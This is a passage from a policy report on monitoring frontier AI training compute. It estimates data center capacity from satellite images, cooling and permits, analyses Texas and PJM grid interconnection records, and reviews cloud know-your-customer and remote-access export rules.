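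$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 211.7 \text{ MW}.$$

The two results differ by less than 1%, but they may not describe the same equipment. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environment agency, gives the same flow for 14 towers in two buildings. The seven towers at one building would account for half that flow, or about 106 MW. Perhaps Epoch AI's 210.5 MW also covers both buildings and its description mentions only half of the towers. If not, the model's estimate was too high by a factor of two. This uncertainty matters for judging the method because Epoch AI has obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases, presumably including Omaha.

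The lower figure looks right for this site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the current database entry, lists 79 MW of IT power per building. That is plausible with 106 MW of cooling if one tower is a spare, but not with 210 MW. The generators are also consistent with this. The fact sheet lists 81 large ones, which together burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW of heat at full load. At 35 to 40% efficiency, they can supply 207 to 236 MW of electricity, enough for the roughly 190 MW that two such buildings would need at a PUE of 1.2.

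Estimates from different evidence don't always match so closely. An air permit from Clark County, Nevada, covers 21 new generators and 15 new cooling towers at a data center belonging to the company Switch. The generator engines total about 51 MW, but the towers' water flow corresponds to only 27 MW of heat. Spare generators or additional cooling that needs no towers could explain the difference. An official could not tell from the permit alone whether the new data center was closer to 25 or 50 MW.

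### From power to chips

Other equipment in and around the servers also uses part of the IT power, including ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Epoch AI allows for it with a factor of 1.74, based on the specifications of one of Nvidia's Blackwell servers. If each AI chip draws 1,000 watts, a site with 100 MW of IT power can hold

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \text{ W}}{1{,}000 \text{ W} \times 1.74} \approx 57{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

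The Abilene site can be used to check these assumptions. Crusoe, which built it, disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips and 103 MW of IT power for each building, or 2,060 watts per chip with the other equipment included. The calculation above assumed 1,000-watt chips, which came to 1,740 watts each with that equipment. An official using that figure would have estimated 59,000 chips per building, 18% too many.

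The chip model matters more than its exact power draw. When Epoch AI doesn't know the model, it infers it from who owns the chips and when the building opened. It assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, for instance. At Omaha it estimates that three buildings with the same 79 MW of IT power hold 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, because Google filled the newest one with newer chips. The differences between companies can be just as large:

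| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Nvidia | 369 | 446,000 | 1,210 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

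These are all Epoch AI's estimates. An official who estimated Horinger's computing capacity from its power and assumed it used American chips would get a figure about two and a half times too high.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. Where Epoch AI could check its cooling model against another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by as much as a factor of two.

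Even so, the estimate is often accurate enough to decide whether a site could host a large training run. One Abilene building has the peak performance of 127,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the run would take 16 or 32 days, and the official would still have to treat the building as a possible site for such a run.

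Epoch AI used six sources to estimate the total power of each building at Abilene. Some were direct reports, while others came from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Oracle, which owns the chips, supported this in September 2026 when it announced that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Crusoe had given the same figure for IT power, and multiplying it by a PUE of 1.4 gives a total of 144 MW.

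Epoch AI's largest published error came from misidentifying the cooling system at Fairwater, a Microsoft data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The researchers applied their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, but later learned that the fans were part of a dry system, which blows air over sealed pipes. A dry-system fan removes much less heat than a fan of the same size in a tower, where evaporating water removes most of the heat. According to Lockwood, whose website catalogues large computers, dry cooling covers over 90% of the facility. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building at 369 MW of IT power, so the first result was three to four times too high. The researchers noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed an error of 50%.

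The cooling model doesn't work at all for Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as companies pack more power into each building.

Dates can also be wrong, because a building can look finished from outside before its chips are installed and running. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four of Abilene's eight buildings were probably operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there, the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now lists the other two of those four as starting in late May, so the April estimate of working capacity was twice the true figure.

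Images also go out of date. The database lists all eight Abilene buildings as operational from November 1, but its latest high-resolution image of the site dates from July 27. Epoch AI estimated the November date from how long an earlier building had taken. It finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by about a third every three months. An official who relies on a three-month-old image of one of the largest sites could therefore make an error about as large as the cooling model's typical error.

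### Substations and turbines

The Federation of American Scientists pays more attention to the power equipment, which gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on fans. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility published a satellite image in July 2024 that marked an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. An image from October 2025 showed a third substation about the size of the second. The federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, for a total of roughly 300 MW.

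That total agrees with the site's published capacity, while the cooling estimates range from 200 to 500 MW. The utility had announced the extra 150 MW months before the image was taken, so the test was not blind. The federation's analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two groups are not fully independent. Without the utility's label on the second substation, there would have been nothing to compare the third with.

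Images can also show equipment that the permits leave out. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. An official relying on the permitted number would have underestimated how much electricity the site could generate. After public complaints, xAI removed the extra turbines, and an October 2025 image shows 12.

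Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whom the federation cites, were more sceptical. They argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type and their power use from satellite images. They are right about the type, which Epoch AI has to infer from ownership and dates. Epoch AI's results since then suggest they were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. The federation proposes photographing the foundations before the roof goes on to estimate how many rows of racks will fit inside. Once a building is finished, ordinary images reveal much less, and an official would need other evidence, such as thermal images, to judge how heavily it is being used.

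### What the database misses

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI now reports 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, which brought coverage to the 46% estimated for early December 2026. The interval around that figure is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the capacity of its sites and the world total.

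The other half or so skews toward smaller and older sites, because Epoch AI mostly starts with the largest ones, which attract news coverage and are hard to hide, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Small sites matter to an official because a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 10 MW for a month. A developer could do such a run in an older building or a rented part of a shared data center without clearing any land.

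Most of the sites are in the United States, and Texas has 15, more than any other state. The 46% figure is worldwide, but coverage is almost certainly better in the United States than in China. Epoch AI tries to compensate by including smaller sites abroad, but it often has less evidence about them. Its timeline for Abilene uses regulatory filings and drone images as well as satellite images and company statements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a data center in Inner Mongolia, China, lists no regulatory filings among its main evidence.

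Huawei began clearing land for three zones in Horinger in October 2023, and Epoch AI found that only two of them have the cooling capacity typical of AI work. Epoch AI judged that three buildings were operating by August 2026, partly from the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. The local government announced in September that the builder had completed an acceptance filing for a fourth building. Epoch AI allows three months for installing servers, so it expects that building to start operating in late December.

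The number of chips is less certain. Reports put the capacity of a building now under construction at 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, but also suggest that only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. Epoch AI multiplies these two figures to estimate the chip count. Its estimate would be too high by about half if only 50% of the building's racks turned out to be occupied, and too low by about a quarter if all of them were.

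A November report, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. The newer figure for Colossus 2 in the table above lowers this to 5.5%. Horinger could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days at 40% utilization. The comparison doesn't show how much computing capacity China has in total, because Epoch AI may have missed other Chinese sites.

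### Plans and buildings

Permits and announcements disclose plans, but the buildings are often finished later than scheduled. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* relays a Financial Times report of April 16, 2026, that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, the projects likely to be more than three months late included some for Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies denied that they were behind.

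One of the disputed sites is a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas. The developer, Vantage, had promised the first building for the second half of 2026. Index.vn, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that SynMax saw clear development on only one of six plots in early April and thought December 2027 was the earliest likely handover. In an image from April 14, Epoch AI saw that workers were already roofing the first building. Google's first two Omaha buildings began operating about six and eight months after their roofs were complete. The Texas building is larger, but at a similar pace it would be ready in early 2027, later than Vantage promised but well before SynMax's date.

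In *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, SynMax describes the analysis behind its forecasts as "purely observation-based", with no permit reviews or interviews with developers. This protects the forecasts from optimistic announcements, but SynMax also can't use a filing that explains why a plot is still empty. SynMax sells its data, so it has an interest in showing that public schedules are unreliable.

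SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing forecast, was less alarmed. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report that in six months their forecast for the data centers that North American hyperscalers build themselves had moved by only about 1%, and their forecast for space that other companies build and lease out had moved by less than 5%. They were disputing a different claim, that half of the capacity planned for 2026 would be delayed or canceled. They argue that most of that capacity consisted of early announcements without financing or equipment orders, which nobody should have expected in 2026. Their forecast can stay steady while many announced schedules slip because they had already discounted those schedules.

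They also document delays. The developer of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but satellite images from mid-December showed enough working cooling for only about 25 MW. In the United Arab Emirates, the Federation of American Scientists found a similar gap at a 100 MW data center in Ajman. Its developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the initial phase to December 2026.

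Epoch AI's own forecasts have held up better, although they were also too early. In November 2025 it expected the first phase of Fairwater to open in March 2026, and Microsoft said it opened on April 16. Epoch AI also expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026, but now estimates that this happened around the start of November. Later phases are harder to predict. Epoch AI first expected all of Fairwater to be running by September 2027. In May 2026 an image showed that Microsoft had regraded part of the land for a new design with nine buildings, and the forecast is now May 2028.

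Permits can give early notice of an expansion. In its July 2026 notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed allowing 24 more cooling towers and 76 more large generators at Google's Omaha site. Two months earlier, the land for the fourth and fifth buildings was still empty. The notice came about 18 months before January 2028, when Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open. An official might reasonably allow for a delay of several months for a building already under construction, but one that has only been announced could be years late or never be built.

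Images of construction can also make a project look closer to completion than it is. At Stargate's site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, a satellite image from February 2026 showed foundation work under way, and in June Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at the site's gas supply. State regulators had postponed their decision on the site's turbines, Oracle had switched its plans to fuel cells, and the pipeline to feed them still lacked federal approval. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site's first power in 2029.

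## What grid connection requests say about future capacity

A finished data center can't be used for training until it has power. A company that wants hundreds of megawatts from the grid has to request them from a utility, often years ahead, so its interconnection request may be on file before satellite images show any cleared land.

Much of the public information on grid connection requests comes from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state. PJM, which runs the grid in a region from Virginia to Illinois, has had the most dramatic problems with data centers already connected.

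### From application to connection

The customer applies to the local utility, giving the site, the peak load and the date it wants power. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid. In a steady-state study, they check whether lines and transformers would overload, even if a piece of equipment failed. In a stability study, they check whether voltage and frequency would settle again after a short circuit. The customer then learns how much power it can have, when, and which upgrades the grid needs first.

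Until summer 2026, Texas utilities studied each large connection request separately and ERCOT reviewed the results. *Large Load Development*, from the regional grid reliability monitor Texas RE, explains that the number of requests overwhelmed this process. On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved studying requests in groups. The first group, Batch Zero, is for loads of 75 MW or more, and ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026) schedules the results for April 9, 2027. In *ERCOT Update* (2026), ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told state senators that each project would get a megawatt allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032.

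Applicants must provide much more than a site's address and the amount of power they want. ERCOT (2026) lists proof that the developer controls the land, progress on permits, plans for backup generators and power supply, and any substantially similar requests the developer has made. Some of the more advanced projects must also confirm who the end customer is, and ERCOT can ask for the contract. An official who saw that contract might learn which company will use the building, although that company could be a cloud provider that rents its chips to others.

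The developer must also submit a dynamic model, a mathematical description of how the site's power draw responds when the grid's voltage or frequency changes. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable on first review.

Since February 2026, ERCOT has done a last study of every large load only five to eight months before it first draws power, according to *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026). The site still needs ERCOT's approval before the utility can energize it, meaning switch on its connection.

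### What the public can see

ERCOT publishes totals by stage, size, region and project type, but its status reports don't name the projects. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) merges some categories with fewer than five customers to protect those customers' data. *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, from the independent tracker LLI Radar, combines 30 of these reports going back to 2022 but gives only the megawatts at each stage.

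Billo reported that about 3.9 GW of large loads expected to start in the last quarter of 2026, including 1,889 MW in ERCOT's North weather zone. A member of the public would have to match the total to building permits and satellite images to find out how many data centers it includes and whose they are. An official with access to ERCOT's files could look up the sites directly.

### Why the totals are too high

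Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that requests in Texas grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. By June 2026 they had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) notes that this total is more than five times the Texas grid's record peak demand.

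In its monthly report for April, ERCOT (2026) divided the requests by stage:

| Stage in April 2026 | Load (GW) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
| Later planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **445.8** | **100%** |

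ERCOT had approved about 9 GW, or 2% of the total requested, and had observed less than 6 GW in use. The 6 GW figure adds up each site's highest consumption so far, so the sites may draw less in an ordinary month. It also includes cryptocurrency mines and other large loads unrelated to AI.

Most of the requests are less than two years old, and their developers never planned to be running by now, so it would be wrong to conclude that 98% of the requests are fake. When the total was a little over 200 GW, Henry reported in *Large Load Update* that most projects were planned to start by the second quarter of 2028.

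Still, many of the requested projects will never be built. Developers can file a request before they have a tenant, financing or equipment, hoping to sell the site once it has a place in the queue. They can also ask several utilities for the same power and build wherever they get a connection first. A 500 MW project filed with three utilities adds 1,500 MW to the total. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that ERCOT often has only minimal information about a request. In early 2026, ERCOT received 137 new submissions for about 140 GW, an average of about 1 GW each, which is more than Colossus 1 and Fairwater's first building draw together.

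The deadline for Batch Zero gives some idea of how unreliable the total is. On July 28, Vegas counted 498 GW of requests. Of these, 315 projects with 274 GW had no qualifying study, and another 47 projects with 20 GW had not submitted a dynamic model. These fairly basic paperwork requirements excluded 59% of the load, leaving about 205 GW.

Even 205 GW is well over twice the state's record demand. Projects in the study require security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. This could deter a speculator without a tenant, but it is only about 0.1% of Epoch AI's $38 billion estimate for the cost of a gigawatt of computing. ERCOT sent regulators a preliminary forecast of 368 GW of demand by 2032 but acknowledged that actual growth would probably be lower.

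In an accident on July 22, 2026, data centers in Virginia drawing about 3.8 GW dropped off PJM's grid within moments, so at least that much data center load must have been running in PJM. That is nearly two thirds of the 5.9 GW of large loads that ERCOT had observed in operation in Texas.

### The disconnections in Virginia

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. The grid's protection equipment cleared the fault correctly, but data centers using 2,970 MW switched to their backup supply. The drop in load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The American Public Power Association reports that demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators cut generation to match and returned the grid to its normal limits in nine minutes.

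This was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, but not the first. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centers in the same area disconnected and stayed off the grid for hours. Equipment had repeatedly tried to restore a faulty line, so the data centers experienced six faults in about 82 seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) explains that many sites count voltage dips and switch to backup power after a set number. In a similar event in February 2025, most of the disconnections followed the third dip.

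Data centers disconnect from the grid to protect their computers. A large battery system (the uninterruptible power supply) takes over when the grid voltage looks unsafe, and diesel generators follow if the problem lasts. The owner chooses the settings, often doesn't disclose them, and can change them with a software update. Grid planners who know only a site's location and peak load therefore can't predict when it will disconnect.

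The dynamic models are supposed to fill this gap but are largely untested. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents and found no model of a specific data center that anyone had successfully checked against a measured disturbance not used to build it. None of the grid operators' procedures they examined requires such a check with a passing standard set in advance. An official should treat a submitted model as the developer's description of its equipment, which may be wrong or out of date.

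A sudden drop in the power a data center draws from the grid can also have causes other than a pause in training. Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Data Center Load Reductions*, show that when a site switches a fifth of its equipment to backup power, steady measurements at the grid connection can look identical to those from a site whose computers are doing a fifth less work. An official could therefore mistake a data center on diesel power for one that had paused a training run. High-speed recordings of the first moments of the drop can sometimes distinguish the two cases, but otherwise the official needs data from inside the site.

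### New duties to disclose

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 (SB 6) in 2025. According to Compute Law Blog, it allows the utility commission to write connection rules for sites above 75 MW and to lower that threshold if necessary. The rules that implement the law include the disclosures about similar requests and backup generators. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) was still working from the commission's proposed connection standards, and the rules for Batch Zero took effect only in July.

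Less than a month later, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's connection process. According to the Office of the Texas Governor, developers must disclose details including who owns and controls the project, its expected peak and annual electricity use, any generation on site, and its water supply and cooling technology. An official could use the peak and annual figures to work out how steadily the developer expects to run the site. The ownership information could help identify the company behind a project whose permits name only an unfamiliar subsidiary.

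ERCOT has stopped approving new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more while the audit lasts. In August, it expected the pause to affect 17 sites by the end of the year, with a combined peak of 6,608 MW over five years. All 17 had finished every other step. The pause is unusually strong evidence that these sites were not yet using grid power, but it gives no information about sites that ERCOT had approved earlier.

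ERCOT sent utilities its provisional decisions on Batch Zero on September 3. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) warns that projects can still lose their place if they fail verification. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT aims to file the audit results on December 10, a week before the commission meets. A separate report will cover effects on local communities, and only its confidential version will identify the projects that didn't respond.

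The federal rules are mainly about keeping the grid stable. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, issued a Level 3 alert on computational loads. In it, NERC asks grid companies for better models and studies of data centers, and for instruments that record how these sites respond to disturbances. Level 3 is NERC's most serious kind of alert, but the energy analyst Brandon Owens notes that such an alert is not an enforceable standard.

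On July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by December 31, 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, this set will not specify the voltage and frequency disturbances that data centers must withstand without disconnecting. PJM expects those requirements in 2027. Meanwhile, some utilities have begun to limit how much a site's power use may fluctuate.

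For an official looking for training runs, the most useful part of the federal order may be the registration criteria that NERC has to draft. Data centers don't currently have to register with NERC as computational loads. If the largest ones had to, there could be a national list of them, including those in states without anything like the Texas audit. The list's usefulness would depend on the size threshold and on who may see it.

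### Power that bypasses the grid

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can build its own power plant. The American Public Power Association reports that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, though they may have to register with the Texas utility commission. The totals in the table would not include such a site, even if it held many chips.

More often, a site combines behind-the-meter power with a grid connection. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) states that its connection process has covered both stand-alone loads and loads built beside power plants, so these sites should at least have connection requests on file. The meter readings can still greatly understate how much power a site uses. If a 1 GW campus had a gas plant the size of the 933 MW one Crusoe has proposed at Goodnight, the grid might supply as little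 as 67 MW, and one of the world's largest data centers would look fairly ordinary in the utility's records.

Large power plants are hard to hide. They need air permits, and their turbines show up in aerial photographs, as they did at Colossus 1. A gas plant also needs a pipeline, and the pipeline's owner knows how much fuel it delivers. An official who finds a large building with only a small grid request should look for a gas connection before concluding that the building is mostly empty.

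### How much warning a request gives

Grid connection requests become more reliable evidence of future capacity as a project nears its start date. A new request may come years before a data center opens, but the project may never be built. It is much more likely to go ahead once the developer has posted security, signed construction contracts and ordered equipment that takes 18 months to deliver. By the time ERCOT includes the project in the final stability assessment, an official has roughly half a year's notice. In August, ERCOT expected the assessment for projects starting in the first quarter of 2027 to include six loads totaling 1,959 MW, and the next one to include up to 17 loads totaling 6,874 MW.

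Even a firm request gives only a rough idea of computing capacity. If a developer asks for 1 GW and the site has a PUE of 1.4, about 714 MW would reach the computers. At the 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, the site could hold chips equal to about 890,000 H100s. But if the site opens in 2029, it will probably have chips that aren't on sale today. Google's newest building at Omaha has almost three times the computing capacity of its oldest one on the same IT power, so an estimate made years ahead could be far too low even if the power figure were exactly right. The estimate could also be too high at first, because a large site may take years to reach the peak load in its request.

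Small sites need less paperwork. A data center just under 75 MW could stay out of Batch Zero. Under the same assumptions, it could hold chips equivalent to 66,000 H100s and perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 44 days. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines between 25 and 75 MW, with a combined load of about 8.8 GW. Its August request for information covers sites of this size, but a site too small to be covered could still perform a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

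The requests also don't show what the computers will do. The Texas commission has considered a separate customer class for "large computational load", which Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* describes as sites where computing equipment accounts for at least half of demand. The class would exclude steelworks, but it would include cryptocurrency mines, clusters serving chatbot users and clusters training frontier models. An operator that later changes how a site is used, as happened at Colossus 1, has no reason to file a new request.

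## Identifying who uses the computers through cloud customer records

A data center operator that rents out its chips has to know whom to bill, so its cloud customer records can identify the company using a site. Satellite images and grid connection requests rarely reveal this.

### Owners and tenants

At Stargate's Abilene site, Crusoe built the data center buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI rents them. An official would find Crusoe through building permits and Oracle through chip sales records, but neither would lead to OpenAI, the company most likely to train a frontier model there.

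Developers and cloud companies often keep their arrangements secret, so even Epoch AI sometimes can't tell how much of a site a tenant uses. The tenant's share matters as much as its name. With all of Abilene's chips, a tenant could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days at 40% utilization. With a tenth of them, it would need four weeks. If ten unrelated tenants each had a tenth, the site could be full and busy without hosting any frontier training run.

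Resellers make it harder to identify who uses the chips. These companies rent chips from a large cloud provider and then rent them to their own customers, so the provider's records may name only the reseller.

### What a provider knows

In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked how cloud companies check their customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarizes the answers. Providers collected no standard set of data from new customers, but they normally required an email address and a payment method. That is weak proof of identity, since anyone can open an email account under a false name.

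A customer planning a frontier run would find it much harder to stay anonymous. Suppose it reserves 16,000 H100s for 90 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $69 million, so the provider would negotiate a contract and want to know who was going to pay. The provider would also have the number of chips, their type and the length of the rental, which are enough to estimate the most training the customer could do:

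$$16{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400 \text{ s}) \approx 5 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the customer would need about 80% utilization, far above the usual 30 to 50%. So the provider could be fairly confident, without looking at the customer's data, that this rental alone would not be enough to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The network layout is a clue to what a customer plans to do with the chips. Training one model on 16,000 chips requires fast connections between all of them, whereas a customer running a chatbot can divide the chips into small groups that barely communicate. A customer that insists on one fast network for every chip is probably planning to train, although it may only want to keep the option open. The provider can also measure how much data passes between the machines and how much power they draw, without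 reading the data.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argue that providers already have most of the information they need to determine how much computation a customer has used and whether the work is large-scale training or inference. Their claim is stronger for the amount of computation, which follows from ordinary billing records. To tell training from inference, a provider would have to record network traffic or power use over time and interpret the patterns. Some customers also rent whole machines and install all the software themselves, which can prevent the provider from reading the chips' activity counters.

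### The 2024 know-your-customer proposal

A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to verify who its customers are and, in some versions, to report what they do. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, based on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The second, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, added foreign customers who train large AI models.

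The proposal applied to American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning remote access to servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, points out that the proposal also covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. These are useful to hackers but have little to do with training a model.

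Under the first main clause, each provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would have to find out which customers were foreign and verify their identities. The minimum information included name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account.

If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance Scrutiny on Foreign Access to US Infrastructure* describes these as individuals who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25% of it. If five investors each held 20%, none would meet the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to determine which of them, if any, exercised substantial control.

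A second clause would have required an American provider to make sure that its foreign resellers verified their own foreign customers and passed on reports of any large training runs. This would have partly closed the gap in the provider's records, but only if the resellers did the checks properly.

The third clause is the most relevant to an official looking for training runs. A provider had to report when it had knowledge of a transaction that "could result in the training" of certain large models by a foreign person, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). This trigger was broader than the "known instances" of such training that the National Law Review describes. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately not asking. A change to an existing contract could also trigger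 a report if it made such training possible.

The duty covered large models whose capabilities could help with malicious cyber activity. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions and update them as the technology changed. Until the Secretary did so, Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, performed on a cluster that was housed in one data center and had fast internal networking and a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

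The order required each report to identify the foreign customer and disclose that a qualifying training run existed. Under the draft rule, reports would also include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the chip model. Such a report would give an official evidence of both capacity and purpose, plus a date on which to check for activity.

But the clause covered only foreign customers. OpenAI could have rented 100,000 chips from Oracle and trained the largest model in the world without triggering a report. Under the proposal, the only record of an American developer would have been the check confirming that it was American.

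President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order still supported the identity checks, but the department appears never to have issued a final version of either part. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar. The bill would let providers voluntarily tell the department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, which suggests that providers had no general duty to report.

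### Remote access by foreign customers

Export controls are the more active source of cloud records in late 2026, though for years they hardly applied to cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not legally buy. In May 2025, the bureau warned that training models for Chinese companies could require a licence, but only if the supplier knew the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

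The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes much further. As Morrison Foerster explain, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China. This unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 15,824 units, and the threshold corresponds to

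$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758 \text{ H100s.}$$

That is a very small cluster by frontier standards. It would draw about 1 MW, too little to stand out in satellite images or utility records, and at 40% utilization it would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Any Chinese company renting enough chips abroad for a frontier run would far exceed the limit. Splitting the rental across several buildings would not necessarily keep the company under it, because the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centers that are networked to work as one.

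The control also applies when a data center abroad takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. A data center that was already serving these customers above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or indirectly controls their customers. By the spring, the bureau's files could contain a partial list of large Chinese cloud customers around the world, as declared by the data centers that serve them.

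The list will have at least two gaps. The first is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems can run on the same chips as frontier training, so a tenant could obtain the chips for an exempt purpose and later change the software. The landlord would then need a licence, but would know to apply for one only if it noticed the change.

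The second gap concerns chips inside the United States. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents American chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by letting the bureau regulate remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senator McCormick's office had announced a Senate version the month before in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

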